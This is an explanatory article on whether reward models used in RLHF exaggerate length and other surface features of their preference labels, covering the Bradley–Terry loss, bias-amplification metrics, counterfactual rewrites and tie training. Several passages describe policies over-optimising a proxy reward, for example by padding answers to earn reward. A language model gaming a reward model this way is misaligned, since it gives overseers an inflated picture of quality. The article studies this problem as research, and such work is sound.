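# Do reward models exaggerate length and other surface features of their training labels?

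## What is a reward model and how does it learn from comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The network learns to predict those picks. Developers then use its scores in place of human judgments to train a second model, the language model that users will talk to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

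Two OpenAI papers established the familiar form of RLHF for language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to produce summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to instructions of every kind and called the result InstructGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes newer pipelines with many more stages, some of which replace the learned reward with an automatic check that a piece of mathematics is correct. Reward models built from preferences are still used. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training, for example, combined them with such checks.

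### One comparison, step by step

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that records which answer someone chose. For example, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) prints two answers to a prompt asking why adults don't roll off the bed. One is a single sentence explaining that adults have developed a muscle memory that keeps them still in their sleep. The other starts from the same idea and continues for six more sentences, adding that moving about at night is uncomfortable, that falling out could hurt, and that some sleepers may choose to stay where they are. It concludes that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

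Suppose a labeller reads both answers and picks the short one. The reward model receives only that choice, without the reason for it and usually without any measure of how strong the preference was. Even when labellers rate answers on a scale, the most common practice, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to keep which answer was preferred and discard by how much. The reward model has to use thousands of other pairs to infer what made the short answer better.

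The reward model scores each answer separately. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number. Suppose the short answer gets 0.4 and the long one 1.4. The margin is the reward of one answer minus the reward of the other, and in training it is always chosen minus rejected. Here the short answer was chosen, so the margin is −1 and the model ranks this pair incorrectly.

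To get from a margin to a probability, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a margin of 1 gives 73%. The margin is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller will choose A. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change any of the probabilities, so only differences between rewards matter. A reward of 1.4 therefore means nothing by itself, and developers often shift the scale to make zero a meaningful reference point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that answers written by their own labellers had an average reward of zero.

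The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With natural logarithms, it comes out like this:

| Margin | Probability given to the actual choice | Loss | Fall in loss per small unit of extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
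| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which sets how strongly a pair changes the network's weights. A pair that the model gets wrong changes them a lot, and one that it already gets right changes them less. The slope never quite reaches zero, so widening a margin that is already on the correct side still lowers the loss. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) think this happened with their reward models, which appeared to keep widening the margin on pairs that people had found easy because this was a safe way to lower the loss.

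In the bed example, the loss on the pair is 1.31, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the short answer's score relative to the long one's. The adjustment works through whatever internal features distinguish the two answers, including brevity, word choice and the absence of a silly conclusion. Because the same weights score every answer, it also changes the scores of other answers with those features. Over many pairs, features that regularly accompany chosen answers gain weight, and those that accompany them only by accident should mostly cancel out.

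Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass through the data, so they processed each prompt's pairs as a group instead. Training for one pass remains the usual practice. The labels are also noisy. The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the right margin is small for many pairs. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%.

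### What happens to the scores

Developers use a trained reward model in one of two main ways. In the first, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The classic choice is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which keeps each update small. This process repeats over many thousands of prompts, with no human looking at the answers.

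Left alone, this loop could carry the policy a long way from sensible prose, so developers subtract a cost. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward as

R = r(prompt, answer) − β · log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the price. Averaged over the policy's answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, hence the name KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues used a β of 0.04. At that price, an answer that has become 22,000 times as likely as it used to be has a log ratio of 10 and pays a penalty of 0.4. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind that the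 reward model saw in training, where its scores have some claim to be right.

The second way is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This also moves the output away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and about 5.9 for 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to compare the two methods. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-n sampling, so if 16 answers are about equally good, even a small weight on length can decide which one the user sees.

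Both methods search for high reward, so both will find answers that the reward model scores too highly. Gao and colleagues measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. As the policy's score from a small model went up, its score from the gold model rose at first and later fell. A KL penalty did not help much in their set-up, where it worked about as well as stopping early. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier seen the same rise and fall with human judges, and under the heaviest optimisation their reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) formalises the problem with a true reward that nobody observes, a proxy fitted to M comparisons, and a policy that may drift only so far from its start. How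 far it should drift depends on M, because more comparisons make a better proxy.

### Surface features and spurious features

A writer could pad the one-sentence answer about the bed with an opening remark that the question is interesting, a restatement of the point about muscle memory, and a closing summary. The answer would be perhaps three times as long, but the reader would learn nothing more. Length is a surface feature, a property that can change while the substance stays the same. Lists, bold text and jargon are others.

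A spurious feature is one that predicts the labels in the training data but does not make an answer better. Whether something is a surface feature depends only on the text, but whether it is spurious also depends on the labels and on real quality. Some surface features are spurious, but others are not. Numbered steps in a recipe, for example, may well help the cook. Spurious features can also be less visible than a list. In one of the datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues studied, the answers came from 21 different language models, and the reward models were sensitive to which one had written an answer. Knowing which model wrote an answer may help predict whether it wins, but does not make the answer better.

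Length is hard to interpret because it can be either harmless padding or a sign of something real. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative, and another of their examples supports this. They asked the model which of four mixtures a magnet would separate. Before reinforcement learning, it answered in a few words, choosing paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly chose the iron and aluminium nails and explained why the other mixtures would not work, so a judge would be right to prefer the longer answer.

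The same is true of summaries. A longer summary can cover more of the original post, and Stiennon and colleagues' summaries improved most in coverage. Their trained models also wrote longer summaries than the human-written references. When they controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the model's summaries to the references fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%, so most of the advantage did not come from length.

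Whether a reward model favours length depends partly on its labels. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, reward and length had a mildly negative correlation, about −0.3. They suggest this is because a short refusal is often the harmless answer.

### Slightly or strongly?

A reward model may give longer answers higher scores simply because it was trained on labels that favour them. The scores would need further explanation if they favoured length more strongly than the labels do.

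Singhal and colleagues used three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the labels came from the number of votes on Stack Exchange answers. RLCD contains artificial dialogues in which a language model wrote the better and worse answers under different instructions. The longer answer won in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the pairs respectively, which is not far from 50%. A reward model for WebGPT whose only input was which answer was longer would reach its lowest loss by giving the longer one a 55.7% chance of winning, which takes a margin of only 0.23.

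The actual reward models seemed to favor length more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. WebGPT had the strongest correlation even though its labels leaned least toward longer answers. This is only suggestive, because a share of pairs and a correlation can't be compared fairly without a common scale.

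An earlier hint came from Stiennon and colleagues, who asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the gap between the model and people grew to 13.8 percentage points. The model scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

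When labels slightly favour longer answers, the reward model may favour them slightly or strongly, and the right fix depends on which. If the model only reproduces the preference in its labels, the developer needs better labels, from people who have clear instructions to ignore padding and enough time to follow them. Such labels are expensive; the training set of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of hours of labellers' work. But if training exaggerates the preference, cleaner labels would not solve the problem. Even a slight preference for length would be enough to cause the exaggeration, and some preference will nearly always remain because longer answers are sometimes better. The developer would then have to change the loss or the way the network trains.

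## How would one tell that a reward model exaggerates a feature?

To show that a reward model exaggerates length, a researcher has to measure, on the same scale, how strongly length predicts the labels and how strongly it predicts the model's scores. Researchers studying image classifiers met this problem first and called it bias amplification. Their definitions apply to reward models with a few changes.

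### Bias amplification in classifiers

The first metric came from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They used imSitu, a collection of photographs with labels for the activity and for the person doing it, and trained a model to predict both. Their bias score for an activity is the share of its images in which one gender appears:

bias(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

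where c counts images. In the training labels, the score for women and cooking was 0.66. In the model's predictions on new images it was 0.84, so the model had amplified the association by 0.18. The average over all activities, counting each one towards the gender that its training labels favoured, was 0.050.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this metric. It tracks only associations above an even split, so it can miss a model further weakening an association that is already below one. It can also get the direction of an association wrong. In COCO, another image collection, men outnumber women by about 2.5 to 1 and appear in 56% of the images with an oven. The metric therefore counts ovens as associated with men, although women appear with them more often than their overall numbers would suggest. When a model linked ovens to women even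 more strongly, the metric was −0.10, which wrongly indicated that the bias had shrunk. Finally, the metric doesn't distinguish the error of predicting a keyboard because the image shows a man from that of predicting a man because the image shows a keyboard.

Their directional version fixes the true value of one variable and looks only at predictions of the other. For an attribute A and a task T, it starts from

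Δ = P(model predicts T | A) − P(T is true | A)

It reverses the sign of Δ where A and T are negatively associated in the data, then averages over all combinations. A separate figure swaps the roles of A and T.

In a preference pair, A is which answer is longer and T is which answer wins. Only the direction from A to T matters, because a reward model does not have to predict length. The problem with the ovens goes away too, since every pair of unequal answers contains exactly one longer answer. The measure reduces to:

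amplification = share of pairs in which the model scores the longer answer higher − share of pairs in which labellers chose the longer answer

The last term is the length heuristic accuracy, which Singhal and colleagues compute as the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer. A result of zero would mean that the model is exactly as biased toward length as its labels, not that it ignores length. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) make this point about the directional measure in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*.

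### A slight tendency and a hard choice

This measure has a weakness, because it reduces every prediction to yes or no. Wang and Russakovsky noticed that Zhao and colleagues' COCO model labelled 75.6% of the images as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2%. They moved the cut-off between "man" and "woman" until the two figures matched. This lowered amplification on the original metric from 0.040 to 0.001 without changing the model.

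A reward model has no cut-off to move, since it simply favours the answer with the higher score, and the distortion can be much larger. Take again the WebGPT reward whose only input is which answer is longer. Its best margin follows from the 55.7% of pairs that the longer answer won:

ln(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 0.23

Its stated probability matches the labels, so it is calibrated and exaggerates nothing. But it picks the longer answer in every single pair, and the formula above would report an amplification of 1 − 0.557 = 0.443. Now multiply the margin by ten:

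| | Calibrated reward | Inflated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in favour of the longer answer | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| Predicted chance that the longer answer wins | 55.7% | 90.9% |
| Average loss on the labels | 0.69 | 1.11 |
| Correlation between margin and which answer is longer | 1 | 1 |
| Share of pairs in which the longer answer scores higher | 100% | 100% |

The inflated reward is badly wrong about the labels, but the last two rows can't distinguish it from the calibrated one. The reason is clear from the formula for correlation:

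corr(reward, length) = cov(reward, length) / [sd(reward) × sd(length)]

Dividing by the standard deviation of the reward removes its scale, which is where an exaggeration of this kind would appear. Comparing length's correlation with the labels to its correlation with the reward does not help much either. In this example, the labels have a correlation of only 0.557 − 0.443 = 0.11 with which answer is longer, because labellers often disagree with the rule. The calibrated reward has a correlation of 1 because it contains no such noise. A high correlation shows that length accounts for most of the variation in a reward model's scores, but it does not prove that the model exaggerates length.

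Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for classifiers in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*. They calculated how often the best possible classifier would predict the more common of two groups with bell-shaped features. If that group makes up three quarters of the data and the groups overlap heavily, the classifier predicts it almost every time, and any correction would make it less accurate. Because the classifier must choose one group for each example, it can turn a slight tendency in the data into a nearly constant prediction even when it has learned perfectly.

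Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. Best-of-n sampling would always return the longest answer under either reward in the table. In reinforcement learning, the size of the margin matters because it has to offset the KL penalty. With the penalty coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, a margin of 0.23 offsets a log ratio of almost 6, while a margin of 2.3 offsets almost 60. The inflated reward could therefore pull the policy much further towards long answers.

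### Three yardsticks for label strength

Even with probabilities in place of hard choices, a researcher has to decide what to compare the model with. Wang and Russakovsky measured how strongly FitBERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences, linked occupations to pronouns. For the same outputs, amplification was 0.137 if "he" and "she" should be equally common, 0.037 against the frequencies in Wikipedia, and −0.125 against American labour statistics. Like sentences with gaps, most preference pairs have no correct answer that would determine which benchmark to use.

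For reward models, the simplest yardstick is the raw association between the feature and the labels. Write Δf for the amount of the feature in answer A minus the amount in answer B, with length in hundreds of tokens, for example. Logistic regression then finds the β that best fits

log-odds(A chosen) = β · Δf

so β is the change in log-odds per unit of the feature. The researcher fits the same equation to the reward model's predicted probabilities on the same pairs. If β is 0.1 for the labels and 0.3 for the model, the model exaggerates the raw association threefold. Unlike a correlation, this figure keeps the scale. It does assume that each extra hundred tokens counts the same, which is a rough assumption. Stack answers average 236 tokens and RLCD answers only 45, so a hundred more would be a moderate addition to one and would triple the other.

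The raw association mixes length with everything that tends to accompany it. The adjusted association holds other features fixed by adding them to the equation:

log-odds(A chosen) = β · Δf + γ₁ · Δg₁ + γ₂ · Δg₂ + …

where the g's might be correctness, the number of lists and so on. The two values of β can differ a lot, even if length has nothing to do with quality. Suppose the longer answer is clearly better in half of the pairs and clearly worse in the other half. Quality adds 2 to its log-odds or subtracts 2, and length always adds 0.53. Labellers then choose the longer answer in 92.6% of the first half and 18.7% of the second, which averages out at 55.7%.

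A reward model that reproduced these probabilities exactly would have a length weight of 0.53. Comparing that with the 0.23 from the raw percentages would wrongly suggest that the model more than doubles the preference. Counting only which answer it scores higher would wrongly suggest that it understates the preference, because it scores the longer answer higher in only 50% of the pairs. The weights differ because length has little room to change the outcome when quality has almost decided it, so a substantial effect on each pair looks small in the overall percentages. The comparison is fair only if one fits the same equation, with the same features, to both the labels and the model.

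A model can also match the raw association and exceed the adjusted one. Suppose labellers care only about correctness, longer answers are more often correct, and the reward model cannot detect which answers are correct. Its best prediction may then be to give the longer answer a margin of 0.23. The model is calibrated on its training pairs, but it rewards length, which the labellers did not care about, so a policy could earn reward by padding its answers.

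The adjusted association is hard to estimate because nobody has a full list of what the labellers cared about. Leino and colleagues could compare a trained classifier's weights with the ideal weights because they had generated the data themselves. In real preference data, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of any good quality that is correlated with length and missing from the equation. Adjusting for too much also causes problems. For example, adjusting for the number of facts in an answer removes from the estimate one of the legitimate reasons for preferring a longer answer.

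The remaining yardstick is how people's preferences change when only the feature changes. For length, a researcher makes a longer version of an answer with the same substance and asks people which they prefer. This comes closest to answering the question of a developer worried about padding. But it replaces the training labels with new judgments, often from different people, about answers that a machine has rewritten. A model could favour length more than the new judges do simply because its original labellers did too.

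### Rewriting an answer twice

Counterfactual pairs, in which two versions of an answer differ only in one feature, are hard to make. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use a language model to write them and then correct for its mistakes. Their target is the average effect of the feature on the reward:

effect = E[r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without it)]

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The naive approach takes the average reward of all the long answers in a dataset and subtracts the average reward of all the short ones. If the long answers also happen to contain fewer typos, the naive figure includes the effect of the typos.

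Comparing each answer with a longer or shorter rewrite can mismeasure the effect of length, because language models also tidy up whatever they rewrite. One answer in the data of Reber and colleagues, about the controls in first-person shooter games, begins in lower case. The reward model ArmoRM scored it 0.117. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, and the score rose to 0.155. That suggests length added about 0.038, but GPT-4o had also cleaned up the prose. They then had GPT-4o shorten the new version. The result was still tidy and scored 0.147, so between the two tidy versions, length added only about 0.007.

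RATE always compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. With Re(y, long) for a rewrite of y that makes it longer, the difference for an answer that was originally short is

δ = r(Re(y, long)) − r(Re(Re(y, long), short))

and for an answer that was originally long it is

δ = r(Re(Re(y, short), long)) − r(Re(y, short))

The estimate is the average of δ over the dataset. Reber and colleagues proved that it is correct on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must be the same, on average, in both directions of rewriting, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of everything else.

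The RATE paper tests its method, the double rewrite, in cases where the right answer is known. One experiment added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel, and measured how the opening vowel affected a reward model's scores. The true effect should be about zero. As the number of typos increased, the naive method and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. Another experiment used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate of the effect of length shifted strongly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted a little, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly moved.

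On several high-ranking reward models, the naive method estimated much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of naive measurement. This seriously challenges any claim that rests on correlations alone, including claims based on the figures for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. But they did not measure how much people preferred the longer versions, so their result is not quite evidence against amplification. They also reported effects in standard deviations of the reward, which can't be compared directly with the log-odds in a set of labels.

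Length poses a further difficulty. GPT-4o corrects typos both when it lengthens an answer and when it shortens one, so the effect of those corrections cancels. But lengthening an answer usually means adding material, and shortening it means removing material, which makes the first assumption doubtful. The estimate then includes the value of whatever GPT-4o added.

### Comparing the model with people

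Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to make counterfactual pairs for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They then collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. This allowed them to compare reward models with people on the same answers, using two rates:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[r(more) > r(less)]

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ | 1[r(more) > r(less)] − 1[most people prefer more] |

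Here "more" and "less" are the versions with more and less of the feature, N is the number of pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. Skew measures only the model's preference, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compare it with the share of pairs in which the majority of humans prefer that version.

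The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the model and the majority disagree. It can detect errors that skew misses. If the model and the majority each prefer the longer version in half of the pairs, but in opposite halves, their skews are identical and the miscalibration rate is 100%. But the rate does not show the direction of the error, so a model that undervalues a feature can score as badly as one that overvalues it.

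Both rates record only which answer is preferred, not by how much, so they have the same problem as the 55.7% example. Suppose that lengthening an answer always adds 0.53 to the log-odds that a person will prefer it. Each person then picks the longer version 63% of the time, and a majority of three people picks it 69% of the time. A reward model with the correct margin of 0.53 would score the longer version higher every time. Its skew would be 100%, compared with 69% for people, and its miscalibration rate would be 31%, even though its probabilities were perfect. No model could reach a miscalibration rate of zero if the human majority is partly a matter of chance, though Bharadwaj and colleagues say an ideal model would.

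Chance probably played a large part in the votes on length. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people choosing between the two answers by tossing coins would average 75%. The score was 71.9% for length, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness, which three of the paper's own authors judged. Voters could also declare a tie, so the comparison with coins is inexact, but the length votes were still close to random. Removing the pairs without a clear winner left 89 pairs, so a percentage based on them has a margin of error of about ten points.

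The rewriting was not perfect either. In one example pair for length, the original sentence says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version is wordier, but it also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so a reader could reasonably prefer it for its content.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculate how strongly each feature correlates with the model's choices and with people's choices on these pairs, and with the labels in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. This still compares noisy human votes with a model that always makes the same choice. A fairer test would compare the average probability that the model gives to the longer version with the share of individual votes that version received. In the example with a margin of 0.53, both would be 63%. The test requires margins in log-odds, which Bradley–Terry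 training produces, so a developer who has rescaled the rewards would have to undo that first.

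## Does the Bradley–Terry loss exaggerate features even with unlimited data?

A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons to the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss does not exaggerate the raw association between a feature and the labels. It can still give weight to a feature that the labellers ignored. Both results follow from a condition that holds at that minimum.

### The condition at the lowest loss

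Let the reward be a weighted sum of features,

r = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

where f₁ might be length and f₂ the number of lists, and training chooses the weights θ. As before, Δf is the difference in a feature between answers A and B. Let t be 1 if the labeller chose A and 0 if the labeller chose B, and let p be the model's predicted probability of A. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight θₖ is then −(t − p) · Δfₖ. At the lowest average loss, these slopes must average out to zero:

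average of (t − p) · Δfₖ = 0, for every feature k

The average of t · Δfₖ measures how strongly the feature is associated with the labellers' choices, and the average of p · Δfₖ measures how strongly it is associated with the model's predictions. The condition makes these averages equal. If the feature is which answer is longer, the model's average probability for the longer answer must equal the share of pairs that the longer answer won, which was 55.7% for WebGPT. If the model's average were 60%, lowering the weight on length would lower the loss.

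The argument also applies to nonlinear reward models. Their last layer usually computes a weighted sum of the network's internal state, so a fully trained network meets the same condition for any feature that such a sum can express. The argument holds even if the labels are poor or people don't choose as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes.

But the condition constrains only averages, so a model can overrate the longer answer in some kinds of pairs and underrate it in others, as long as the errors cancel.

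### A claim that spurious weights survive

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that preference training gives weight to spurious features however much data there is. They mostly study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same logistic loss, but calculates the margin from how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the starting model. Their mathematics also covers ordinary reward models if the rewards are linear in their features.

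Their analysis divides the features into causal ones, which determine how good an answer is, and spurious ones. It describes each pair by the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. Let μ be the average of these differences, and let Σ be the second-moment matrix, which holds the average product of every two differences. While margins are small, 1 − σ(z) is roughly 1/2 − z/4, and the condition at the lowest loss becomes a linear equation. For an ordinary reward model, it is

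½μ − ¼Σθ = 0, so θ = 2Σ⁻¹μ

With one quality feature q and one spurious feature s, the spurious weight is

θₛ = 2 (Σ_qq μₛ − Σ_qs μ_q) / (Σ_qq Σₛₛ − Σ_qs²)

The μₛ term comes from what Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, where chosen answers have more of the feature on average. The Σ_qs term comes from the correlation between the feature and quality. According to their theorem, if either μₛ or Σ_qs is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero only for a set of values that a random draw would never hit.

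The sample size does not appear in the formula, so Moya and colleagues split the drop in performance on new data into two parts. One comes from imprecise estimates of the weights and shrinks with more pairs. The other comes from the difference between the new data and the training data, and more training pairs from the same source do not change it. They add that a spurious weight does no harm as long as the feature's relation to quality stays the same.

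In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) make the stronger claim that spurious features get weight even with infinite data and labels that never favor the worse response.

### When the spurious weight is zero

The special set in the theorem includes an important case. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model with true weights θ†, and the true weight on the spurious feature is zero. Take a pair in arbitrary order, with feature differences Δ. The labeller chooses A with probability σ(θ†·Δ), so chosen minus rejected equals Δ with that probability and −Δ otherwise. On average that is

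[2σ(θ†·Δ) − 1] Δ ≈ ½(θ†·Δ)Δ

and averaging over all pairs gives

μ ≈ ½Σθ†

The labels do not affect Σ, because reversing the sign of Δ leaves every product the same. Substituting this μ into θ = 2Σ⁻¹μ gives θ†, whose spurious weight is zero. In the two-feature formula, μₛ = ½Σ_qs θ†_q and μ_q = ½Σ_qq θ†_q, so the two terms cancel even though neither is zero.

The result holds without the approximation, because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and θ† makes them equal. No other weights do, unless some feature is an exact combination of the others.

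Moya and colleagues' algebra is correct, but their theorem lets μ and Σ take any values, whereas Bradley–Terry labels relate them in a way that makes the terms cancel. The set of values for which this happens is mathematically negligible, but it describes the data that a developer hopes to have.

A spurious feature keeps a weight only if it predicts the labels beyond what the model's quality features predict. In the linearised solution, this means exactly that the part of length that a weighted sum of the quality features can't predict must differ, on average, between chosen and rejected answers.

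Here is an example in which every difference is +1 or −1. The better answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. Labellers ignore length and give the better answer log-odds of 1, so they choose it 73.1% of the time. The longer answer then wins 0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 26.9% = 63.9% of the pairs. This gives μ_q = 0.462, μₛ = 0.277 and Σ_qs = 0.6, and so

θₛ = 2 (0.277 − 0.6 × 0.462) / 0.64 = 0

Length predicts the labels quite well but gets no weight. The next table gives the exact optimum with unlimited pairs for this case and three variations.

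| Case | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Share won by the longer answer, in labels and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees quality perfectly | 1.00 | 0 | 63.9% |
| The same, but labellers add 0.2 to the log-odds of the longer answer | 1.00 | 0.20 | 67.7% |
| Model judges quality correctly in 80% of pairs | 0.43 | 0.43 | 63.9% |
| Model cannot see quality | – | 0.57 | 63.9% |

When labellers slightly prefer longer answers, the model learns that preference at its true strength. When the model judges quality correctly in only 80% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to length, length is an equally reliable guide to the better answer and gets the same weight. The model then matches the raw association but exceeds the adjusted one, because the labellers gave length no weight. More comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.43 more precise. Moya and colleagues are therefore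 right in this case that data from the same source cannot help, though a model that judged quality more accurately would rely less on length.

The model without a quality feature predicts a 63.9% chance that labellers choose the longer answer in every pair. Labellers actually chose it 73.1% of the time when it was better and 26.9% of the time when it was worse, so the model is badly wrong about the fifth of pairs where the longer answer was worse. The condition at the optimum still holds because the overestimates on those pairs cancel the underestimates on the rest.

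### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy called tie training, which changes the training data but not the loss. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features. The developer tosses a coin to decide which answer to label as chosen, then adds the pair to the ordinary training pairs.

The two answers in a tie are equally good, so their quality features don't differ, and the slope of the loss for the quality weight is zero whichever answer the coin picks. Ties do change the spurious weight on length. Suppose the model currently gives the longer answer a margin of 1. If the coin picks the longer answer, the pair raises the length weight with a slope of 0.27. If it picks the shorter one, the pair lowers the weight with a slope of 0.73. Over many ties the weight falls until the margin reaches zero, the only point where the two effects balance.

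Under some simplifying assumptions, Moya and colleagues show that ties multiply the spurious weight by at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

where α is the share of ordinary pairs, λ is the variance of the spurious differences in those pairs and σ² is their variance in the ties. With 30% ties and five times the variance, the factor is 0.32. Their simulations with linear models matched the formula.

Ties can affect the quality weight indirectly. In the example where the model judges quality correctly in 80% of pairs, suppose the developer makes ties 30% of the training set, and the tied answers also look equally good to the model. The weight on length falls from 0.43 to 0.29, and the weight on quality rises from 0.43 to 0.48. On the original pairs, the model now gives the longer answer a 60.8% chance of winning on average, although it actually won 63.9% of the time. The ties make the model understate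 how often longer answers won, but bring the model closer to what the labellers cared about.

To test the method on a language model, Moya and colleagues invented a hotel-choice task. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which of two hotels was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and several other attributes did not affect a hotel's true value, but they correlated with it in the training data at a strength of 0.99. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, with DPO on 5,000 pairs. Then they tested it on pairs with the same correlation, with the correlation removed, and with it reversed. In the versions that included ties, ties made up 30% of the training pairs.

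| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differ greatly in spurious attributes | 92.4% | 82.85% | 86.7% |
| With ties whose spurious attributes follow true value | 91.2% | 81.85% | 76.9% |

The model trained on ordinary pairs clearly used the spurious attributes. It must also have learned a lot about real value, because a model that used only the spurious attributes would have got almost every reversed pair wrong. The extra data that came with adding ties does not explain the whole improvement, because the two kinds of tie came in equal numbers and had different effects. In a separate series of runs, making 10% of the pairs ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making 50% of them ties.

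Oddly, the model with the more useful ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. If ties merely shrank a positive weight towards zero, it should have done worse with the correlation reversed. This may be because each of these ties gave one hotel the best value of every spurious attribute and the other hotel the worst. Such ties penalise the combined effect of the attributes, but the model can still overvalue lobby size and undervalue building age by the same amount. Those errors would cancel when all the attributes move together, but not when they vary separately.

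The experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models. The data are synthetic, and the model reads both hotels in one prompt and picks one, whereas a reward model scores each answer alone. The spurious attributes also indicated the right answer almost directly, while the model had to work out true value from several facts. Any good predictor would have used the spurious attributes, so the result does not show that the loss exaggerates features.

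Real ties are harder to obtain. If the people judging the answers prefer long ones, they may call a long answer and a better short one equal, and training on such pairs preserves their bias. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports that, in experiments on translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened performance, while versions of the loss with a separate outcome for ties avoided this. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) found that some ties correct a model more than others.

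### How real training departs from the ideal case

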